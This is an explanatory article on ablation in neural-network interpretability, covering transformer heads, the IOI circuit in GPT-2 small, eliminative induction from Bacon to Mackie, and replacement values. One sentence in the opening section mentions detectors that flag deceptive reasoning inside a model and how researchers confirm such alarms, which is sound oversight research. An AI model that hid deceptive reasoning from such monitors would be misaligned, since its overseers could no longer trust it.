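# Removing parts of a neural network to find what causes its behaviour

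## What it means to remove a part of a network

Ablation is a method for finding which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher disables one part while the network runs, measures how the output changes, and attributes the lost behaviour to that part. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. These computations need explaining because people design only the training procedure that produces them.

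The reasoning comes from neurology, where physicians since the nineteenth century have inferred the function of a brain region from what patients lose when an injury destroys it. In the 1980s and 1990s psychologists applied the idea to connectionist models, small neural networks that served as theories of reading or memory. They deleted units or connections and compared the resulting errors with those of patients. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, date the first signs of the present wave to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to force single neurons on or off in word representations and image generators. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the practice in language models to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT and found that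 most of them contributed little to its performance.

Today researchers often use ablation to test a hypothesis they formed by other means. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning in people and language models, first ranks attention heads by how strongly they respond to a problem's content or to its abstract form. It then switches off more and more of the highest-ranked heads, up to half of all heads in the model, and compares the damage with that from switching off randomly chosen ones. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) repeats an ablation at successive stages of training to track how much a small model depends on a few heads to separate the senses of ambiguous words. Ablation also has a use in safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that when a detector flags deceptive reasoning inside a model, researchers can tell whether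 the alarm is false only by intervening on the model.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned vector that represents the token and its position, and then passes through a series of layers. At the end, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

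Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. These comparisons give each position an attention weight, and the head gathers information from each position in proportion to its weight. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the block's neurons, though Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry in an output vector.

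A component here is any part of a network that a researcher can disable separately: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of many neurons). A component's activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given input. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Heads and MLP blocks share a property that makes them easy to take out: each adds its output to the residual stream. If *h*₀ is the embedding, *a*ₖ,ᵣ the output of head *r* in layer *k*, and *m*ₖ the output of that layer's MLP block, the stream after layer *L* is

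$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{r} a_{k,r} + m_k\Big).$$

Textbooks describe an attention layer as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is equal to a sum with one term per head, and that the heads of a layer run in parallel and independently of one another. Removing a head therefore means leaving out its term. The residual stream vector keeps its length, so every later component still receives an input of the usual format. In a network without a residual stream, where each layer's output is the only input of the next, deleting a layer would leave the next one without an input.

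Removing a head can change the output by more than the head's direct contribution, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, the first in favour of the answer "Mary" and the second in favour of "John", and the output is the first minus the second. The embedding supplies (0.2, 0.1), head A adds (2.0, 0.5) and head B adds (0.4, 1.0), so the stream holds (2.6, 1.6) and the output is 1.0. Without head A, the stream holds (0.6, 1.1) and the output is −0.5. The drop of 1.5 equals head A's direct contribution, 2.0 minus 0.5. Suppose an MLP block after the heads then adds half of the first number to the first number. With head A, the block adds 1.3 and the output is 2.3. Without head A, it adds 0.3 and the output is −0.2. Removing head A now lowers the output by 2.5, of which 1.5 is its direct contribution and 1.0 is the reduction in what the MLP block adds.

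So the outputs add up, but each later output depends on the sum before it. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each component reads it, a step called layer normalisation, and so a removal slightly changes the weight of everything that remains.)

### Ablation and the ablation effect

To ablate a component is to replace its activation, while the network runs, with a value meant to carry none of the information under study. That value is the replacement value; it may be zero, an average, or an activation from another input, and the choice can alter the result. The learned weights stay as they are. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to do it: the program multiplies every component's output by a gate ξ, which is 1 for a component in normal operation and 0 for an ablated one. For the heads of one layer this gives

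$$a = \sum_i \xi_i\, h_i W_i,$$

where *hᵢ* is the result of head *i* and *Wᵢ* is its slice of the output matrix. The gate acts on the stream itself, so the head's influence on all later layers disappears along with its direct contribution to the logits. In the invented example, this is the difference between a loss of 2.5 and a loss of 1.5.

The ablation effect is the chosen measure of behaviour on the intact model minus the same measure on the ablated model. Write *M* for the measure, *f*(*x*) for the model's output on input *x*, and *S* for the ablated component or set of components, with activation *h*ₛ and replacement value *h̃*ₛ. Then, as Barez and colleagues define it,

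$$E(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x \mid h_S \leftarrow \tilde h_S)\big),$$

and the effect on a behaviour is the average of *E* over many inputs that call for that behaviour. If higher values of *M* mean better performance, a positive effect means that the component supported the behaviour under these conditions, and a negative one that the model did better without it. For a loss, where higher is worse, the signs turn round.

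*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that a transformer's accuracy on a test task fell from 0.843 to 0.151, an ablation effect of 0.692, when four heads of its first layer were set to zero. With only one of the four at zero, accuracy was between 0.596 and 0.831, depending on the head. The experimenters also removed four other heads of the same layer, and accuracy was 0.847. This second removal is a matched control, an ablation of other components equal in number and kind, which checks whether any removal of this size would have done the damage. The choice of measure matters just as much, because the two removals had similar effects on the model's loss in predicting ordinary text. The loss rose from 1.706 to 1.823 without the four suspected heads, and to 1.802 without the four control heads.

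A matched control is not always available. In one experiment in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the group studied contained 443 of the 1,024 heads in the model Pythia-2.8B, including more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so no separate group could have the same spread over layers. Removing an equal number of the remaining heads destroyed 2.9 per cent of the model's gain from repeated text, while removing the group itself destroyed 97.1 per cent. Despite this large difference, the comparison cannot rule out that the layers mattered more than the particular heads.

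### A standard test case: indirect object identification

Much of what researchers know about ablation in language models comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A difference of zero means that the model gives both names the same probability. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per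 cent of cases.

Others still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token and therefore easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with existing literature. In its run, GPT-2 small reached an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent. The gap from 99.3 per cent could be due to different prompts or a stricter test than a comparison between two names.

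Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the task. A circuit is a small set of components, with their connections, proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. Theirs contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. According to them, it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the proposed circuit |
|---|---|---|
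| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, from what the Previous Token heads supply |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
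| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all heads outside the circuit and left the MLP blocks alone, the logit difference was 87 per cent of its value in the intact model.

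One of Wang and colleagues' experiments illustrates the general procedure. The behaviour is the preference for the right name, and the inputs are the template sentences, in which every name is one token long so that positions line up across examples. The components are the three Name Movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer number followed by the head number, both counted from zero). Wang and colleagues replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This average keeps what sentences from that template have in common but loses the information about which name appeared twice. The measure is the logit difference, averaged over the sentences. The model runs on each sentence twice, once unchanged and once with the three activations overwritten, and the ablation effect is the first average minus the second. The logit difference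 fell by 5 per cent, from 3.56 to about 3.4, so the ablation effect was a little under 0.2.

### Neighbouring practices

Ablation tests parts of the network, whereas input attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME score features of the input. Kadem and Zheng describe SHAP as dividing the credit for a prediction among those features. Applied to the sentence above, SHAP might give high scores to "Mary" and the second "John", which would tell a user what the prediction depended on but not which heads carried the information. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the study of network internals into observation and intervention. Observation alone doesn't help much with finding those heads either. For example, Michel and colleagues found that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the ones whose removal hurt performance most.

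Pruning also removes components, but usually to make a network smaller or faster. Engineers try to find parts whose removal changes nothing, delete them permanently, and often train the remaining network further. Researchers who ablate a component want to measure what changes without it, and they restore it before the next run. The two practices do share a history. Mueller and colleagues report that some researchers in the late 1980s pruned networks to make them small enough to read by hand. The measurements that Michel and colleagues made on BERT are as relevant to compression as to explanation.

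The term "ablation study" also causes confusion, because in machine-learning papers it usually means leaving out one element of a new system's design, training the system again from the start, and reporting how much worse it does. The retrained system may learn another way to do what the missing element did. If someone trained a version of GPT-2 small with eleven heads per layer instead of twelve, it might well complete the sentence about Mary and John as reliably as the original. That result would show that a model can learn the task without the twelfth head, but not what any head does in the original network.

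### From a difference in behaviour to the work of a part

Kadem and Zheng summarize head ablation as removing a head, measuring the change in performance, and inferring whether the task needs the head. The first two steps are an experiment, while the third draws a conclusion about one part of the network from the difference between two runs of the whole network.

In the IOI circuit, the effect of removing a part can be a poor guide to its role. Removing the three Name Movers reduces the logit difference by only 5 per cent, although in the intact model they are among the heads with the strongest direct influence on it. The loss is small because other heads make up for them. Removing the first MLP block reverses the sign of the logit difference, so that the model prefers "John". Even this large effect doesn't show that the block is central to the mechanism, because removing a block that prepared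 every token for all later processing, whatever the task, would produce the same result. Wang and colleagues left the block's role open.

Even when the size of an effect is not misleading, it can fit more than one explanation of what the removed part does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a summary of the IOI circuit, written by the language model GPT-5, in which the S-Inhibition heads suppress the logit of the subject's name, "John". Wang and colleagues found that these heads act a step earlier, on the queries of the Name Movers. Removing the S-Inhibition heads lowers the logit difference under either explanation. To decide between the two, Wang and colleagues had to alter only the signal from these heads to the Name Movers' queries and check the Name Movers' attention. They found that more of it fell on "John".

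## Reasoning by elimination in Bacon, Mill and Mackie

Going from an ablation effect to a claim about one component relies on an old kind of argument, which philosophers call eliminative induction. An investigator lists the possible causes of something and rules them out until only one or a few remain. Francis Bacon described a procedure for this in *Novum Organum* (1620). John Stuart Mill turned it into rules for experiments in *A System of Logic* (1843), and J. L. Mackie worked out the assumptions those rules depend on in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). They wrote about fires, diseases and metals, but their rules and most of their warnings apply to neural networks with little change.

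### Three tables and a step of exclusion

Bacon's worked example is heat. He was looking for the "form" of heat, meaning its law. This form had to be present in every hot body, be absent from every body that is not hot, and increase or decrease with the heat. He began by sorting observations into three tables.

The table of presence lists hot things that otherwise differ as much as possible, including sunlight, flames, lightning, bodies rubbed together, quicklime sprinkled with water, the insides of animals and fresh horse dung. The table of absence lists things that are not hot. There are endlessly many of these, so Bacon admitted only cases that closely resemble an entry in the table of presence. He paired moonlight with sunlight, for example, and the glow-worm, which shines without being warm, with red-hot metal. Some entries, such as bodies rubbed together, have no counterpart, because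 he knew of no body that stays cold when rubbed. The table of degrees lists cases in which heat varies. Animals grow warmer with exercise, a fire grows hotter under the bellows, and an anvil heats up under the hammer.

Bacon next excludes any property that is missing from even one hot body, present in even one body without heat, or found to increase where heat decreases. Light fails all three tests. Boiling water is hot but gives no light, moonlight gives no heat, and red-hot iron is hotter than the flame of spirits of wine but less bright. The sun's heat rules out anything peculiar to earthly matter, and underground fires rule out anything peculiar to the heavens. Bacon thought that people who start from a positive theory rather than exclusions end up with phantoms, because only God, and perhaps angels, can recognise a form at first sight.

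After the exclusions, Bacon drew a provisional conclusion, which he called the first vintage. Heat, he wrote, is "an expansive motion restrained, and striving to exert itself in the smaller particles". He added that anyone who excites such a motion in a body, and restrains it in this way, will produce heat, whatever the body is made of. This is a prediction about the result of an intervention, whereas most of the entries in his tables are things that he or others had only observed.

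A researcher can fill in Bacon's tables for a network by recording its activations without changing them. The invented records below give the activity of three attention heads, from 0 (inactive) to 1, in a model that performs the IOI task.

| Input | Logit difference | Head P | Head Q | Head R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, "John" repeated | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The same pattern in another template | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
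| Three unrelated names | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| "John" repeated after a long digression | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Head P drops out because it is inactive in the second template, where the model still prefers the right name. Head Q drops out because it is just as active when no name occurs twice. Head R remains, and its activity falls along with the behaviour in the last row. But head R may still contribute nothing to the behaviour. The records would look the same if it responded to the repeated name by writing a number into the residual stream that no later component uses.

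Bacon also saw that a table of exclusion is only as good as the list of properties that goes into it, and he admitted that some of his own notions, such as "rarity" (thinness of matter) and "celestial nature", were vague. Researchers have a similar problem when they decide whether to list heads, neurons or directions. False observations do as much harm as vague notions, because a single mistaken instance is enough to exclude a candidate. Bacon rejected the expansion of whole bodies partly because red-hot iron seemed to keep its size, but it grows by about one per cent in length, which is too little for the eye to notice.

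### Five canons for experiments

Mill's chapter *Of the Four Methods of Experimental Inquiry* begins with the two simplest ways of finding a cause. The method of agreement compares different cases in which the phenomenon occurs. The method of difference compares a case in which it occurs with an otherwise similar case in which it does not. Mill gave a rule, which he called a canon, for each of these and for three further methods. The title refers to four methods because he regarded the joint method as a modification of agreement. All five have counterparts in work on neural networks.

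| Canon | Rule | Counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | If several instances of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause or its effect | Record the model on varied inputs that all produce the behaviour, and look for a component that is active on every one |
| Difference | If an instance with the phenomenon and an instance without it differ in one circumstance only, that circumstance is the effect, the cause or an indispensable part of the cause | Run the model on the same input twice, once intact and once with one component ablated |
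| Joint method | If the instances with the phenomenon share only one circumstance, and those without it share only the absence of that circumstance, the conclusion is the same as for difference | Look for a component that is active on inputs with the behaviour and inactive on inputs without it |
| Residues | Subtract what known causes account for; the remaining circumstances are the cause of the remainder | Subtract the contributions of the components already measured, and credit the rest to the others |
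| Concomitant variations | If one phenomenon varies whenever another does, some causal connection links the two | Scale an activation down in steps and follow the measure of behaviour |

Bacon's first two tables correspond to Mill's joint method, and his table of degrees corresponds to the method of concomitant variations. The encyclopedia article *Mill's Methods of Induction* illustrates the method of difference with two similar pieces of iron that a smith heats and hammers in the same way. He dips only one into water while it is hot, and that one becomes harder. The dipping is therefore the cause of the extra hardness or an essential part of the cause, but the heating and hammering may be just as essential. Similarly, an attention head whose removal abolishes a behaviour may need many other components to have any effect.

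Mill ranked the method of difference above the method of agreement. He argued that agreement can at best establish that a circumstance is either the cause or another effect of the same cause, which is the doubt about head R. Only the method of difference, he thought, can settle which it is. He therefore regarded conclusions from a few agreeing instances as suggestions for experiments. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* likewise starts with recorded responses and then uses ablation.

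Scaling a head's output can show how the effect changes between full strength and removal, whereas an ordinary ablation measures only those two ends. In the invented example of the previous section, the output was 2.3 with head A and −0.2 without it. With head A's gate at one half, the head adds (1.0, 0.25) instead of (2.0, 0.5), the stream holds (1.6, 1.35), the MLP block adds 0.8 to the first number, and the output is 1.05. This is halfway between the two earlier outputs, so the output falls in proportion to the gate. If the MLP block instead responded only to the amount by which the first number exceeded 2, the output would fall quickly until the gate reached 0.7, and more slowly after that. Mackie pointed out that the canon of concomitant variations identifies only which factors matter, and working out the law that connects them with the effect is a separate task.

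The method of residues needs more care. The heads of the IOI circuit left 13 per cent of the logit difference unaccounted for, and by this method the remainder would be attributed to the heads outside the circuit. *Mill's Methods of Induction* explains that such a subtraction isolates what the remaining causes do on their own only if the effects of all the causes add together. If some of the missing 13 per cent arises only when a head inside the circuit and a head outside it act in combination, that part can't be attributed to either head alone.

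### The method of difference as an argument

Mackie showed that Mill's canon of difference needs a general assumption, as well as two observations, to identify a cause, and that with this assumption the conclusion follows deductively. Applied to an ablation, the argument is as follows.

1. The intact run and the ablated run differ in only one candidate cause, component A.
2. The list of candidates includes everything that could make a difference to the behaviour.
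3. The behaviour has a cause, which consists of one or more of the candidates.
4. The behaviour occurs in the intact run and fails in the ablated run.
5. Therefore component A is the cause or part of it.

Outside a computer, it is hard to be sure that two cases differ in only one respect. In Mackie's example, a piece of blue litmus paper turns red when someone dips it into a liquid. Something else might have changed unnoticed at the same moment, so a careful observer dips more pieces until a repeated coincidence becomes too unlikely to take seriously. Such repetition is almost unnecessary with a neural network, because a researcher can run the same sentence through the same weights twice and overwrite an activation in only one of the runs. Apart from small rounding errors on some hardware, every difference between the runs then comes from the overwritten activation.

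Even so, many activations differ by the end of the run, because every component after the ablated one receives a different input. The premise that the runs differ in only one way therefore holds only for which components compute their own outputs, not for the activations they produce. In his litmus paper example, Mackie counted as part of the dipping any other relevant change that it always brings with it through some causal link. On this reading, the changes in later layers count as part of the removal. Ablation also has no exact counterpart to leaving the paper dry, because some other value always replaces the head's activation.

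A neural network's clearest advantage for reasoning by elimination is that its candidate causes can be listed. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive science*, Mill's eliminative reasoning starts from an assumption about the possible causes, which the investigator may later have to revise. Mackie thought that people ordinarily limit the list by looking for causes close to the effect in space and time. In GPT-2 small, a researcher can list all 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks and read or overwrite the output of each, and nothing outside the computation interferes. But a complete list of heads and blocks may still be a poor list of causes, because it omits any direction in the residual stream to which several heads contribute, and because a single head may do two unrelated jobs.

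The reasoning is still valid when the list of possible causes is coarse. If two cases differ in a cluster of factors, it follows from Mackie's argument that the cause lies somewhere in the cluster, and later experiments can narrow it down. People can discover that wine causes drunkenness before they know that it contains alcohol. Similarly, a researcher can first find that a layer of a network matters, then a head within the layer, then a direction in the head's output.

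The premise that a cause exists holds almost automatically for a single sentence, because a network computes a fixed function and its logits on that sentence depend entirely on the input and the weights. It is much less certain that a behaviour has the same cause on every input. "Indirect object identification" is a researcher's description of what many completions have in common, and the model may not produce them all in the same way. An effect averaged over many sentences may therefore mix several mechanisms.

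The argument also gives a conclusion only when the behaviour fails. Mackie says that the method identifies relevant factors but does not show that the others are irrelevant. If ablating component B changes nothing, the premises do not entail that B contributes nothing. *Mill's Methods of Induction* states that this conclusion needs the extra assumption that the effect responds to a change in any one of its causes while the others stay constant. A picture hanging from two nails violates this assumption, because it stays up when someone pulls out either nail. Networks often violate it too, which makes it risky to rule out a component because ablating it alone changed nothing.

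### Several causes and mixed effects

Mill knew that his canons simplified the world by assuming that each effect has a single cause and stays distinct from the effects of other causes. In a later chapter he dropped both assumptions, calling the complications this introduced the plurality of causes and the intermixture of effects.

Plurality of causes means that the same effect can have different causes on different occasions, which undermines the method of agreement. Suppose that circumstances A, B and C precede the effect in one case, and A, D and E in another. A is the only shared circumstance, but C alone may have produced the effect in the first case and E alone in the second. Mill's example is two great artists whose upbringings share one feature. That feature need not explain their greatness, since people can become great artists in many ways. Likewise, one attention head may be active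 on two sentences while two other heads supply the answers, one for each sentence.

According to Mill, the method of difference is free of this defect. If B and C occur without the effect, and the effect appears when A is added, then on this occasion A was the cause or an indispensable part of it, whatever causes the effect elsewhere. This is true, but it applies only when the effect comes and goes with A. If B could also produce the effect and was already present, adding or removing A would make no visible difference. Redundant components in a network are a plurality of causes present at the same time, so removing one of them may not change the network's behaviour.

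Plurality of causes also affects how much repetition helps. Mill held that repeating an observation guards against mistakes about the individual facts, but that more cases of the same kind don't rule out any more candidate causes. Cases that differ in new ways do help, because if the factor they share were only a coincidence, the effect would need a different cause each time. By this reasoning, one new IOI template with a different grammatical structure might test the proposed mechanism better than another 100,000 sentences from the old templates.

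It can be hard to tell whether an effect has several causes or one underlying cause, and heat is an example. Bacon assumed that sunlight, friction and quicklime must all share one form. Mill listed the sun, friction, percussion, electricity and chemical action as causes of heat, each found by separate experiments. He then remarked that scientists had come to think the heat of friction, percussion and chemical action has one ultimate source. He advised treating causes as distinct until someone finds a common element. Two attention heads that produce the same behaviour on different sentences raise the same question, because both may work by passing the same signal to one later component.

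Mill divided the intermixture of effects into two cases, mechanical and chemical. In the mechanical case, each cause continues to have its own effect, as when several forces act on a body and its motion is the combination of them all. In the chemical case, the separate effects disappear and new ones replace them, as when hydrogen and oxygen lose their own properties in forming water. He argued that nobody could predict water from studying each gas separately, so an experimenter has to combine them.

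Transformers contain both cases. The residual stream is a plain sum, so the outputs of the heads combine like forces, but a later component can respond to that sum in a way that resembles chemistry. If heads A and B each add 1 to a number in the stream that starts at 0, and a neuron outputs the amount by which this number exceeds 1, the neuron's output is 1 with both heads running. Ablating either head reduces the output to 0, so the two separate effects add up to 2 although the original output was only 1. If a researcher subtracted one head's effect from the output and attributed the remainder to the other head, whichever head was measured second would appear to contribute nothing.

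Mill considered the mechanical case harder to study by experiment, because the combined effects are all of the same kind and nothing marks where one ends and the next begins. A researcher cannot tell from the size of a logit difference, for instance, how much each head supplied. A chemical effect, by contrast, is a new phenomenon that an experimenter can study like any other, and the compound can often be turned back into its ingredients, as when iron filings take the oxygen out of water and leave hydrogen. For networks the order of difficulty is roughly the reverse. A researcher can read each head's output and calculate its direct contribution to the logits, which Mill's investigator could not do with a natural force. Combinations are harder to study when their effect is not the sum of the separate effects, and Mill's advice still applies to these. Where a product cannot be turned back into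 its ingredients, as he thought was true of complex emotions, investigators have to try the ingredients in various combinations and see what they produce together.

### The house fire and the form of a cause

When causes can combine and replace one another, it is unclear what "the cause" of an effect means. Mackie begins his answer with a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for the fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short-circuit, the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other conditions would not have been sufficient without the short-circuit.

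Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. If A is the short-circuit, X the other factors that had to accompany it, Y all the other ways in which the fire could have started, and P the fire, then

$$P \text{ occurs if and only if } (A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y,$$

where neither A nor X is sufficient alone. To claim that A caused the fire, the experts do not need to know everything that X and Y stand for. They need to know only that A and its partners were present and that no complete alternative was.

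A hypothetical small network gives the right answer when its heads add a total of more than 1.0 in favour of it. Head A adds 0.8, head B adds 0.6 and head C adds 1.5, each only on the inputs to which it responds. On one sentence, A and B respond and C does not, so the total is 1.4 and the answer is right. Ablating A leaves 0.6 and ablating B leaves 0.8, so either ablation makes the answer wrong. On another sentence, only C responds, and its 1.5 is enough. The network therefore gives the right answer when A and B both respond, or when C does. Head A is an INUS condition, and ablating it alone on the first sentence shows that it contributes to the behaviour, even if the researcher does not know about B or C.

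Mackie proves that this works for any such rule as follows. The complete condition for the behaviour can be written as a list of alternatives, each a combination of components that must be running or must not be. The behaviour fails in the ablated run, so none of the alternatives holds there. Alternatives that do not involve A are the same in both runs, so they do not hold in the intact run either. But the behaviour occurs in the intact run, so at least one alternative holds there, and it must involve A.

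How much an ablation establishes therefore depends on what form the researcher can justifiably assume the cause takes. *Mill's Methods of Induction* covers eight kinds of assumption, from a single factor acting alone to any combination of factors, alternatives and absences. Four of them illustrate this for a case in which ablating A abolishes the behaviour.

| Assumed form of the cause | What the ablation establishes about A |
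|---|---|
| A single component | A is necessary and sufficient |
| A single component, or several that must act together | A is necessary, but may need others |
| A single component, or several that can each do the work | A is sufficient, but others may do instead |
| Any combination of components, alternatives and absences | A is a necessary part of at least one sufficient combination |

Here a factor is necessary if the behaviour never occurs without it, and sufficient if the behaviour always occurs with it. For a trained transformer, only the last row of the table is safe to assume without further evidence. A researcher who concludes that one head "performs" a task is assuming a form for the cause that the ablation did not test.

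The weaker assumptions limit the method of agreement much more. Once any combination is possible, establishing that A is sufficient requires cases that combine A with every possible combination of the other candidates. For one head of GPT-2 small, with 143 others, this means 2¹⁴³ cases, or about 10⁴³. Finding the complete condition requires twice as many, because A must also be absent in half of them. No one can run that many. A single ablation needs only two runs, because it leaves most of the condition unknown. Mackie called such results "gappy" causal laws and thought that most everyday causal knowledge consists of them. People know, for example, that sweets cause tooth decay without knowing everything else that has to be true of the teeth.

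Every such result is also relative to what Mackie called a causal field, the range of cases within which the investigator looks for a difference. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other exposed men did not, because in that comparison the exposure is part of the field. When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit of heads, the MLP blocks were part of the field, so the test could not show whether those blocks helped cause the behaviour.

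Mackie's analysis works least well when a second cause would have produced the effect if the first had not. Suppose that Smith and Jones commit a crime, but that the head of their gang would have sent other members if they had not. Mackie still counts Smith and Jones as the cause, because theirs was the only complete set of conditions that was actually present. The Name Movers in the IOI circuit are in a similar position, since the Backup Name Movers can take over when they are removed. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, his later account of the ordinary idea of causation requires that the effect would not have occurred in the circumstances without the cause. Ablation tests this condition, and Smith and Jones do not meet it. In 1965 Mackie thought that people are unsure how to use the word "cause" when two sufficient causes act at once, as when two bullets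 pass through a man's heart together.

A result can also lose its support when someone notices an unlisted factor. Suppose A seemed to be the only difference between a case with the effect and a case without it, but a closer look reveals a second difference, K. If the effect then occurs with K alone and not with A alone, the earlier comparison no longer gives any reason to think that A caused the effect. An ablation can go wrong in this way. Setting a head's output to zero removes the information it carries about the names in a particular sentence, but it also removes any constant amount that the head adds to the residual stream on every sentence, and later components may depend on that amount. If restoring the constant amount alone brings the behaviour back, losing the information about the names did not cause the failure.

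## What stands in for an absent component

When a researcher removes an activation from a network, something must take its place, because every later component multiplies and adds the numbers it receives. Even leaving an attention head's term out of the residual stream is the same as adding a vector of zeros. An ablation therefore measures the effect of replacing an activation with a substitute, and the same head can look important or almost irrelevant depending on the substitute.

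### Six replacement values

In the table below, *h*(*x*) is the component's activation on input *x*, *h̃* is the value that replaces it, *X*′ is another input drawn at random from the same task, and E is the average over such inputs.

| Method | Replacement value | What it deletes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *h̃* = 0 | The whole activation | Nothing |
| Mean | *h̃* = E[*h*(*X*′)] | All differences between inputs | The part that is the same on every input |
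| Resample | *h̃* = *h*(*X*′) | The link between the activation and the current input | The constant part and the usual spread of values |
| Counterfactual | *h̃* = *h*(π(*x*)), where π alters one fact in *x* | The altered fact | Whatever *x* and π(*x*) have in common |
| Noise | *h̃* = *h*(*x* + ε), where ε is random noise added to the embeddings | As much about *x* as the noise drowns out | The rest, which may be a good deal |
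| Optimal | *h̃* = *â*, the constant that changes the model's predictions least | All differences between inputs | A constant fitted to the task |

Counterfactual ablation needs a rule π that pairs each input with a suitable counterfactual input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe one for sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", which GPT-2 small completes with two digits above 89. The rule changes the first year to 1801, so that almost any ending is valid, and leaves the other tokens unchanged. Researchers can also combine counterfactual ablation with mean ablation, as Wang and colleagues did when they replaced the Name Movers' output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

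*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average μ and the deviation δ(*x*) from that average on a given input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(*x*). McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues point out in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resample ablation inserts many activations in turn and averages their effects.

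Suppose a head outputs 8 on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half, and the next layer subtracts 10, so that the result is −2 or 2. Zero ablation makes the result −10 every time. This is 8 too low on half of the inputs and 12 too low on the rest, and the mean squared change is (64 + 144)/2 = 104. Resampling picks the right value half of the time and is otherwise off by 4, which gives (0 + 16)/2 = 8. Mean ablation inserts 10, so the result is 0, which is always off by 2, and the mean squared change is 4. For any constant *a* it is

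$$\tfrac12\big[(a-8)^2+(a-12)^2\big]=(a-10)^2+4.$$

The 4 comes from no longer distinguishing the two kinds of input, which happens with any constant replacement. The other 100 in the zero-ablation figure comes from the distance between 0 and the head's average output, and would remain even if the head output 10 on every input and so carried no information.

Counterfactual ablation can do more damage than resampling in this example. If each input is paired with one on which the head outputs the other value, the result is always off by 4, so the mean squared change is 16. Noise that moves the head's output up or down by 1 gives a mean squared change of only 1, but it removes no important information, because outputs of 7 or 9 are still easy to tell from outputs of 11 or 13.

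### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson explain such differences by distinguishing two kinds of damage. One, deletion, removes information about the input that later components would have used. The other, which they call spoofing, inserts false information, which can lead the model to process the input as if it were a different one. The false information can also contradict what the remaining components convey, so that later activations take values that never arose in training.

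In one illustration, a classifier with two possible inputs relies on a single component to tell them apart and gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information were removed and the model handled its absence sensibly, it would give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss, measured here by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one set of probabilities departs from another), would then be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

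Researchers often say that a bad replacement value pushes a network "out of distribution", or outside the range of activations that occurred in training. Li and Janson consider this test too crude for activations inside a network. A neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the others in its layer, so changing it alone nearly always creates a combination that never occurred before. Many of these combinations are harmless because later components respond to them just as they would to the original. But an activation taken from another real input can give later components false information about the current input, even if the value itself is normal.

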